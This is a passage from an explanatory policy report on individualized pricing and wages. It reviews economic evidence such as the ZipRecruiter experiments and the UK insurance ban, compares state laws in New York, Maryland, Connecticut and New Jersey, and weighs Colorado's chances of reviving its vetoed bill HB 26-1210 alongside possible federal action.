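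A second experiment that fall tested the predictions on a new group of businesses. Those that saw capped individualized prices brought in an average of $41.59 each, compared with $37.79 for a uniform price of $249 and $22.57 for the old $99 price. These figures closely matched the model's forecasts. Consumer surplus is harder to check because nobody can observe the most a customer would have paid. It is estimated from the model, and for the highest prices the estimate relies on guesses far beyond the $399 tested in the first experiment.

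The effect on customers also depends on which uniform price is used for comparison. Every individualized price in the first analysis was above the $99 ZipRecruiter charged before the study, so a customer who got a "low" price of $150 still paid more than before. ZipRecruiter soon raised its price to $249 for everyone, which a ban on individualized pricing would not have prevented. Compared with that price, the capped individualized prices reduced consumer surplus by 11%.

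The businesses that gained tended to be smaller and to employ part-time staff, while larger ones with good benefits tended to lose. Dubé and Misra found that individualized pricing could be preferable to the best uniform price if one gave extra weight to customers who had little surplus to begin with. None of the 62 combinations of customer data they tried gave customers as much surplus as the best uniform price. But limiting the data did not reliably help customers, who did slightly worse when the model used only job benefits than when it could also use the type of company and the number of openings.

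Evidence from one company's business customers is a weak basis for predicting grocery prices in Denver. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) offers a way to study other markets using only prices and quantities before and after a seller starts charging different customers different prices. Suppose a store that used to charge everyone $20 for diapers now charges bargain hunters $18 and hurried parents $24, and sells 60 boxes at the lower price and 40 at the higher one. The bargain hunters gained at most $2 on each of 60 boxes, or $120. The parents who still buy lost $4 on each of 40 boxes, or $160, and any parents who stopped buying also lost something, so shoppers as a group must be worse off. Often the data can't show whether shoppers gained or lost overall, but a regulator with access to a store's sales records could at least find the clear cases.

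### A real ban, in British insurance

In January 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, stopped home and car insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. Many insurers had been using complex pricing techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch, then raising their premiums every year. The regulator expected the cheapest deals for new customers to disappear, but thought prices would fall on average.

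Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) evaluated the reforms for the regulator in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. New customers' average car insurance premium rose by £111.14 after the reforms, while existing customers' rose by £22.71. Those raw figures include a period of high inflation, and new customers are riskier to insure. After adjusting for other influences, Chan and colleagues estimated that the reforms had cut the average car premium by £6.63. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance.

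Bargain hunters lost their discounts, but drivers as a whole paid a little less. The savings may be smaller than the £2.5 billion the regulator originally forecast. Its central estimate for car insurance was about £1.6 billion over ten years, within a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The insurers that answered a voluntary survey also reported higher ongoing compliance costs than the regulator had expected.

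The rule tested here was narrower than Colorado's HB 26-1210. It applied to prices based on how long a customer had stayed, not on personal data in general, and it came with other reforms that made policies easier to cancel. The Colorado bill also mostly did not apply to insurers. Still, this evidence from an actual market shows that a ban can take away discounts without raising the average price.

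Rules that stop short of a ban can affect buyers unevenly. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) models a seller that knows what every buyer would pay but may not discriminate between two groups of buyers. In the model, buyers who value the product most pay the full amount it is worth to them, those in the middle pay less than it is worth to them, and those who value it least go without.

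Buyers also can't count on companies to limit their own use of data. *Profiling and Endogenous Valuation* (2026) models a buyer who can invest in something that makes a product worth more to him, as a restaurant might by building its menu around one supplier's flour. If the supplier can detect this and raise its price, the restaurant may decide not to invest. A seller that foresees this may choose to collect less data, but the arrangement that is best for the seller still leaves the buyer no better off than if he had bought nothing.

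### Why pay is different

Knowing the lowest pay a worker would accept helps an employer only if it has some power over wages. If a driver can easily get $16 for a trip elsewhere, a company can't hire him for $13, even if it knows he would accept that without other offers. Economists call an employer's power to hold down wages monopsony, and measure it by how many workers leave when pay falls. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), a review of earlier statistical summaries, reports that studies that measure this directly typically find that a 10% pay cut drives away only about 14% of workers. In the standard model, an employer would pay such workers 58% of the value of what they produce. A more cautious estimate in the same review puts the gap between pay and that value at about 12%, perhaps because minimum wages, unions and ideas of fairness keep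 employers from using all the power they have.

Suppose a delivery platform makes $16 on each trip before paying the driver, and four drivers would accept no less than $6, $8, $11 and $13. If it must pay everyone the same, its most profitable offer is $8, which attracts two drivers and leaves a total profit of $16. Hiring a third driver at $11 would add $5 of profit, but raising the other two to $11 would cost $6. If the platform can instead pay each driver a different amount, it can hire all four at their minimums and raise its profit to $26. All four then have work, but none earns more than the least he would accept.

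Individual pay offers can help some workers, just as individual discounts can help some shoppers. If the platform could tell the first two drivers from the last two, but couldn't tell the drivers within each pair apart, it would pay the first pair $8 and the last pair $13. Two more people would work, and nobody's pay would fall. A ban would remove the $13 offer. Individual offers might also push pay up if several platforms had good information about the same drivers and competed for them, much as such offers pushed prices down on the street with two stores.

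The argument is weaker for pay. A seller cuts its price for people who otherwise wouldn't buy, and Zhang argues that these people tend to have lower incomes. An employer raises its offer for workers who would otherwise turn it down, but the workers who can do that are those with savings or other work. A driver who has to make rent tonight gets the lowest offer because he will accept it. Individualized pay is therefore likely to shift money away from poorer people, whereas individualized prices may sometimes shift it toward them. Workers also can't spread the risk as shoppers can, since most people buy from dozens of stores but depend on one or two sources of income.

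Setting minimum pay can sometimes help drivers more than banning individual offers. In the example, with a minimum of $13 a trip, the platform would still gain by hiring all four drivers, who would together earn $14 more than the least they would accept. With a uniform wage and no minimum, they would earn $2 more than the least they would accept. According to the review of monopsony research, a higher minimum wage need not destroy jobs where employers have this kind of power.

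Direct evidence on individualized pay is scarce. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025) reviews research in which platforms set pay by algorithm, often without negotiation, and workers find their earnings unpredictable. It also cites a finding that women earned about two thirds of men's rates. But neither finding shows that software estimated what each worker would accept, and the study of British Uber drivers did not test for this. The case for restricting individualized wages rests mainly on reasoning about who can afford to refuse an offer. That reasoning seems sound, but nobody can yet measure the harm.

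### What consumer surplus leaves out

One objection to individualized pricing, that it is unfair, would remain even if every study found that it saved shoppers money. At the same Senate hearing as Zhang, Owens (2026) argued that charging people different prices for the same item based on their personal data contradicts the principle that Americans deserve fair pricing. Zhang answered that a uniform price isn't especially fair if it suits richer customers and shuts out poorer ones.

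Zhang and Owens mean different things by fairness. Zhang asks who ends up with the product. Owens's view is closer to Dubé and Misra's "no envy" test, under which no customer would prefer someone else's offer. In their setting, only a uniform price passes. LPE Project emphasizes a third idea, that a seller should not take advantage of people when they have the fewest alternatives. Consumer surplus doesn't measure this. If a store charges the hurried parent $4 more and someone else $4 less, total consumer surplus is unchanged, whatever the reason for her hurry.

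A second objection is that shoppers lose a common price. The Capitol Forum's *How to Actually Ban Surveillance Pricing* argues that when everyone sees a different price, shoppers have no reference point for a fair one. Economic Liberties' *Five Corporate Loopholes Are Undermining Surveillance Pricing Bans* similarly argues that a customer can't distinguish a tailored discount from the highest price an algorithm predicts she will pay. Competition also depends on shoppers being able to compare prices. The two stores on the street cut their prices because each shopper knew what both would charge her. If she has to log in to five apps to find out, she may stop at the first, which would reduce the benefits of competition.

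Losing privacy is itself a harm. Mabrey, defending the bill, told KUNC that "our phones have become extensions of our brains" and hold people's most intimate thoughts. Someone who dislikes being watched is worse off even if she gets a coupon in return, and someone who fears that searching for an illness will raise a price may decide not to search. The bill would have only partly helped, because companies could still have collected the same data for advertising.

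Finally, people spend time and effort trying to look like customers who qualify for a lower price. Dubé and Misra point out that a loyal buyer of one brand would have to buy brands she likes less repeatedly for a supermarket's software to classify her as price-sensitive. An employer that lied to ZipRecruiter about its jobs might get a lower fee but would also get less suitable applicants. Chan and colleagues describe insurance customers in Britain who had to switch or haggle frequently to avoid annual price increases, which wasted their time and added to insurers' costs. Colorado's bill would still have given shoppers a reason to call and threaten to leave, because it included a defense for cancellation discounts.

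## How have other states drawn the line, and can Colorado try again?

Three states passed laws in 2026 that restrict individualized prices, but each law covers less than HB 26-1210 would have, and none covers pay. Colorado's legislators can try again in January 2027. They will have a larger Democratic majority and a new governor, Phil Weiser, who says he wants narrowly targeted bills.

Legislators proposed far more bills than they passed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counts more than 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing that year. Some laws on "algorithmic pricing" address a separate problem, as Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* points out. California and Connecticut, for example, restrict certain tools that use competitors' data, because such tools can help rivals fix prices. Individualized pricing relies on data about customers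 instead.

National Law Review's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing* describes an example from the FTC's draft policy that helps to compare the main designs. A grocery company charges a customer more for milk because its data show that several children live in her home. Suppose a carton normally costs $4, but the store's app shows this parent $5 and shows $3.50 to a man who often shops elsewhere.

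### New York's notice and the lawsuit against it

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 lets a store use customers' personal data to set prices if it discloses this. The notice reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Bills in Connecticut, Maryland and several other states proposed the same wording, according to Inside Privacy's *State Lawmakers Introduce New Wave of Personalized Algorithmic Pricing Bills*.

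The parent and the man would see the same sentence, and neither could tell from it whether the price was above or below $4, or which facts about them had changed it. The act covers much more than groceries. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation.

The National Retail Federation, which later welcomed Polis's veto, sued to block the act. It argued that the notice violated retailers' free speech by forcing them to attach an ominous message to ordinary discounts. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* (2025) summarizes the judge's reasoning that a state can require a commercial disclosure if it isn't unduly burdensome and is reasonably related to preventing deception.

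That test is lenient, which should encourage other states that want a similar notice. But a trial judge's ruling in New York doesn't bind courts in Colorado, and a longer or more argumentative notice could fail the same test.

A ban is probably easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a required notice. In a 2017 case about credit card surcharges, the US Supreme Court distinguished ordinary price regulation, which limits what a seller charges, from rules about how a seller communicates its prices. HB 26-1210 was mostly the first kind of rule, although a company might have challenged its requirements to explain to workers how their pay was set and to publish procedures.

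New York Governor Kathy Hochul took a free-speech objection seriously when she vetoed a bill in November 2026 that would have made generative AI systems warn users about possible errors. She vetoed it partly because it covered artistic content that isn't meant to be factual, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). A price notice on a carton of milk doesn't raise that problem, because it describes how a store set the price.

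### What Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey enacted

Maryland's Protection From Predatory Pricing Act has been in force since October 1, 2026. It stops covered food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to charge higher prices for certain food, but permits specified discounts and loyalty programs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Senator plans federal push against AI-powered ‘surveillance pricing’*. Mondaq's *The Price Isn’t Right* (2026) quotes a broader passage that prohibits using personal data "to set a price," but it also describes the law as aimed at higher prices.

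Good Good Good's *These 3 states are the first to ban 'surveillance pricing'* reports that businesses have 45 days to correct a violation before the state can act. A supermarket that investigators caught charging parents $5 could presumably avoid a penalty by going back to $4.

The American Economic Liberties Project also objects that Maryland's law leaves out most of the businesses that individualize prices and contains a "consent-based loophole." If accepting an app's terms counts as consent, a supermarket could get consent from most of its online customers. Under HB 26-1210, a shopper's consent would not have been a defense for individualized pricing.

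Connecticut's law, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on June 4, bans surveillance pricing in person. According to ConsumerAffairs, a business can still use personal data to raise a price online if it shows the warning "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The app could therefore charge the parent $5 with the warning, and it would not have to tell the man anything about his $3.50. News From The States calls the law a broad prohibition with exceptions for discounts and for some price differences unrelated to personal data, a description that seems to fit physical stores better than websites.

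It is odd to ban the practice in stores and allow it online, where it is much easier. But Connecticut's warning is far more damaging to a retailer than New York's. A store that had to print it beside a carton of milk might decide not to charge the extra dollar, and the warning would then work much like a ban on price increases.

New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act is the closest to Colorado's bill in design. Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts First-In-The-Nation Private Right Of Action For Surveillance Pricing* (2026) explains that the act covers groceries in a broad sense, including paper products, pet food, cleaning supplies, and health and beauty products. Diapers might well count too. Governor Mikie Sherrill signed the act on July 23, and it takes effect on August 1, 2027.

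The act prohibits varying a price "in whole or in part" because of personal data, so both the $5 and the $3.50 need an exception. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting ‘Surveillance’ Pricing for Groceries* (2026) describes exceptions for specified cost differences and for discounts and loyalty benefits that a store offers openly. The man's private $3.50 offer doesn't seem to qualify. So New Jersey has adopted much the same distinction between public discounts and private coupons for groceries that Polis rejected.

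The argument over discounts was also much the same. The New Jersey Business and Industry Association warned that the law could eliminate some loyalty programs and coupons. In WHYY's *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs the Fair Price Protection Act*, Sherrill answered that "deals are fine, surveillance-driven surcharges driving up costs are not." She is right about a posted sale or an open loyalty program, but she doesn't address coupons that software sends to selected customers.

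New Jersey is also the first of these states to let shoppers sue, individually or as a class. A consumer can claim her actual losses if a store charged her more than other customers because of her personal data. The parent could sue over her extra dollar. A regular customer who paid $4 might also try, arguing that the store's software had left her out of the $3.50 offer. The state can separately seek a fine of $10,000 for a first offense and $20,000 for later ones.

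The table compares the enacted laws with the Colorado bill.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Covers | Prices it restricts | Discounts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | In force | Most consumer sales | None, but requires a notice on higher and lower prices | Tailored discounts need the notice too | Attorney general |
| Maryland | In force | Certain food, at covered retailers and delivery services | Higher prices only | Permits specified discounts and loyalty programs | The state, after 45 days to correct |
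| Connecticut | Signed June 4, 2026 | Retailers and delivery services | Banned in person; a warning on increases online | Has exceptions for discounts | The state |
| New Jersey | Takes effect August 1, 2027 | Groceries and many household goods | Higher and lower | Allows openly offered discounts and loyalty benefits | The state and consumers |
| Colorado HB 26-1210 | Vetoed | Most goods and services, and wages | Higher and lower | Allowed public discounts on equal terms | Attorney general, district attorneys and injured people |

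California came closer to regulating pay-setting software, but its new laws don't cover pay. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on workplace technology, SB 947 and AB 1883. According to Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026), SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire someone. AB 1883 restricts AI tools that collect neural data or recognize workers' emotions.

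As Mondaq describes them, neither bill would stop a delivery platform from offering a driver $13 instead of $16 because he had accepted low offers before. AB 1883 could at most keep some employee data out of a pay formula.

### Broader bans that haven't become law

New York's legislature passed a much stronger measure, the One Fair Price Act, on June 4, two days after the Colorado veto. It would replace the notice approach with a ban on using personal data in algorithms that set prices. *How State Actions Are Reshaping Surveillance Pricing Risk* (Kallen, Auty and Sebastian, 2026) describes it as the first such ban that would cover the whole economy. The bill applies to prices based on personal data "in whole or in part," a lower threshold than that of Colorado's bill, which excluded incidental factors.

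Hochul still hadn't decided on the bill in early December. In *Governor Hochul*, a Bronx Times opinion piece, the bill's sponsors urged her to sign it and said it preserved loyalty programs and senior discounts. Her November veto of another bill is a discouraging sign for them. Technology companies had lobbied against that bill, and she objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach," which is close to what Polis said about HB 26-1210.

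The sponsors' claim that ZipRecruiter increased its profits by 84% when it used customers' data to set prices needs a correction. The figure matches the rise in revenue per business in Dubé and Misra's second experiment. But a uniform price of $249, which used no data about individual customers, brought in 67% more than the old $99 price. Individualized prices brought in about 10% more than the uniform price.

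California's AB 2564, which would have banned individualized prices in retail, failed because legislators ran out of time. KALW's *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026) reports that supporters believed stores could still give discounts if they explained who was eligible. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which co-sponsored the bill, expected the explanations to change behavior, because a shopper might leave if she learned that a store had given her 5% off after figuring out that she needed diapers.

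The California bill still needed a final Assembly vote on the Senate's version and missed the midnight deadline on August 31, according to Novak (2026) in *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*. KALW incorrectly reported that the bill was on its way to Newsom.

Retailers welcomed the bill's failure. Their state association called the bill "overly broad," but the group's president, Rachel Michelin, said California should act if companies use personal information to charge someone unfairly high prices. That could be a basis for compromise in both states. But retailers might still oppose a narrow bill once it is written. In New Jersey, they still warned of lost coupons after legislators limited that state's bill to groceries.

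Illinois and Massachusetts had not passed comparable laws by September, when Greenberg Traurig listed the states with new restrictions. An Illinois bill, HB 4248, proposed more detailed disclosures than New York's. In June, Bloomberg Law's *States Leapfrog California on Privacy Law* (2026) described a Massachusetts privacy bill that would let individuals sue companies. A general privacy law could limit the data companies can use to set prices, but it wouldn't necessarily require them to charge everyone the same price.

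Cities have also started to act. New York's City Council voted 44–5 in November to ban individualized prices for goods and services, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. Violations carry fines of up to $1,000 each, though small businesses get a chance to correct mistakes first. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the ban, which becomes law after 30 days unless he vetoes it. Seattle acted first, in September, according to the same article.

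### Which designs would have satisfied Polis?

Maryland's law best answers Polis's objections. It covers a small part of the economy, and a store doesn't need a defense for charging someone less. It resembles his suggestion of a rule against targeting people with "significantly higher" prices, though it doesn't seem to require that the increase be large. He might still have disliked its list of permitted discounts, but the list matters less because the ban covers only price increases.

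Connecticut's online rule would also have left most discounts alone, and it bans nothing. Its rule for physical stores is closer to what Polis vetoed. New York's notice might have met his test on breadth, since it doesn't prohibit any price, but stores would have to put the notice on coupons as well as surcharges. New Jersey's law and the One Fair Price Act would both have failed his test on lower prices, and the One Fair Price Act also covers every industry.

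The laws aimed at increases share a weakness because someone has to decide what the price increased *from*. In the milk example, the store could raise its listed price to $5 for everyone and then send $1 coupons to every customer except the parent, as in EPIC's six-pack example. A Maryland store might then argue that it hadn't used data to charge anyone more, and a Connecticut website might leave out the warning. California state senator Catherine Blakespear made this point about AB 2564, saying that companies could inflate customized prices and then artificially discount them.

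A law limited to groceries protects people on purchases they can't avoid, but it leaves out hotels, ride-hailing and most online shopping. Grocery shoppers also often have several stores to choose from, and in the economic models, competition can limit the harm of individualized prices. The sponsors' concern about a person who urgently needs something applies at least as much to a rider stranded late at night.

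None of these designs would have helped Polis and the sponsors agree about wages. Maryland's approach does suggest one possibility, barring employers from using personal data to lower a worker's offer. But this rule would have the same problem with baselines, because a platform could cut its standard offer from $16 to $13 and give personalized bonuses to drivers who refuse it.

### A new governor and more Democrats

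In a later interview with The Center Square about his vetoes, Polis said he "personally evaluates every bill" and tries to do what is right for Colorado. He added that he had vetoed bills from legislators he really liked, including six over three years from Kevin Priola, then a Republican. He defended how he makes decisions and gave no sign that he had changed his mind about HB 26-1210.

Weiser, a Democrat who has been Colorado's attorney general since 2019, won the November 2026 election to succeed him. He takes office on January 12, 2027, according to Middendorp's *Colorado Leaders React to Democratic Gains as Ballot Measures Face Pushback*. Weiser knows the subject well, since his department enforces the state's consumer protection law and is responsible for the rules under SB 26-189.

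Weiser's statements don't make clear whether he would sign a new version. In CBS News' *Colorado's Governor elect Phil Weiser says "adjustments" may be needed*, he said bills should be narrowly targeted and the state should use regulations sparingly, which sounds much like Polis's main objection. But he also promised to sign a technology bill Polis had vetoed, which aims to stop the sale of drugs and guns to children on social media.

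Weiser also disagrees with Polis on pricing software. Phil Weiser for Governor (2026) promised in its platform to ban "algorithmic price collusion by corporate landlords," the target of the 2025 rent bill that Polis rejected. The summaries of its housing and economic plans contain no similar promise about individualized prices or wages, and they include a proposal to review the costs and benefits of all regulations.

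A politician can support the rent bill and oppose this one without inconsistency, because antitrust law has long prohibited landlords from fixing prices together. New Jersey passed separate laws on the two practices in the same week. Still, Weiser's promise suggests that he is less worried than Polis about restricting pricing algorithms.

Mabrey promised after the veto that the sponsors would be back in the next session. He and Bacon are in the House, where every seat was on the November ballot. Weissman's Senate term runs until January 2029, so he can bring the bill back himself if necessary. Colorado bills usually become public when legislators introduce them, and the session must begin by January 13. Any new version will show whether the sponsors have narrowed the bill for Weiser.

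Supporters should have the votes to pass something. A bill needs 33 votes in the House and 18 in the Senate, and HB 26-1210 finished with 41 and 19, leaving only one vote to spare in the Senate. Democrats gained seats in November and now have a supermajority in both chambers at once, which CBS News calls a first in the state's history. The Senate margin may therefore be larger in 2027, depending on how the new senators vote.

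The larger majority also makes an override possible in theory. But three or four Democratic senators voted against the bill in 2026, and the sponsors would have to persuade most of them unless the party holds several more seats than an override requires. CBS News notes that getting progressives and moderates to agree could be difficult. Legislators would also have to send the bill to Weiser early enough that he would have to return it before they adjourned.

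The sponsors' best chance is probably to negotiate with Weiser before the bill passes. He told reporters he wants to ask legislators what problem they are trying to solve and to include the people a bill would affect. Polis took no public position until his veto, so the sponsors had little chance to amend the bill to meet his objections.

Supporters could also go to the voters. The governor can't veto a ballot measure, whether it comes from citizens or the legislature. But Colorado limits odd-year ballots to fiscal questions, so a statewide vote on individualized prices and wages would have to wait until November 2028.

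### What the federal government could change

Congress could override a new Colorado law. In May 2025 the US House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI and "automated decision systems," including those that use statistical modeling or data analytics. Most software for individualizing prices would have qualified. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by a vote of 99–1, but a similar proposal could block a new Colorado law even if the law never mentioned AI.

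President Trump has also tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and he criticized Colorado's 2024 AI law by name. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the federal government would still have to persuade a judge to block one. Colorado could expect more resistance to a law about "AI" than to a consumer protection law about prices, especially since a Republican-led agency has criticized the same practice.

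That agency, the FTC, has chosen disclosure over a ban. When it proposed its policy in August, Ferguson said that the FTC "does not have the legal authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances." Under the draft, wherever shoppers would expect everyone to see the same price, a company should clearly disclose that a price is individualized, what it is based on and what types of data are involved. The milk notice would have to be much more informative than New York's. For example, the store might tell the parent that it charged her more because it estimated that she had several children.

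The draft also covers misleading discounts. National Law Review's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes the case of a company that advertises a "special price" without revealing that it used the customer's data to set a higher price than it otherwise would have. This partly addresses the problem of baselines, although investigators would need a company's records to prove what it would have charged without that data.

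The policy is not yet final. The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments, due by September 18, according to Mondaq's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement On Personalized Pricing* (2026). On December 2, Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026) still called it a draft. Even a final version would explain how the FTC intends to apply existing law and leave stricter state laws in place. The FTC has not decided whether an individualized price can be unfair when a company fully discloses it.

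Some critics want more than disclosure, which helps shoppers only if they can buy elsewhere. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* argues that the FTC should limit harmful uses of personal data and give consumers meaningful control over how companies use their data to set prices.

A federal ban would need a new law. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a House bill in July 2025 to ban individualized prices and wages based on surveillance data. In August 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said he would introduce a bill on prices, but ConsumerAffairs noted that he had not released its text. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

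At his hearing, Hawley described a JetBlue customer who reported that a fare rose $230 while he was arranging travel to a funeral. The airline's social media account suggested clearing his browser's cache and cookies. The customer's story is more specific than the funeral story Colorado legislators heard, because it includes the airline and the amount, but it doesn't show that JetBlue used his data. A fare can jump when the cheaper seats sell out, and the advice may have been a routine reply. If airlines do charge mourners more, Congress is better placed than Colorado to stop them, because federal law keeps states from regulating airfares.
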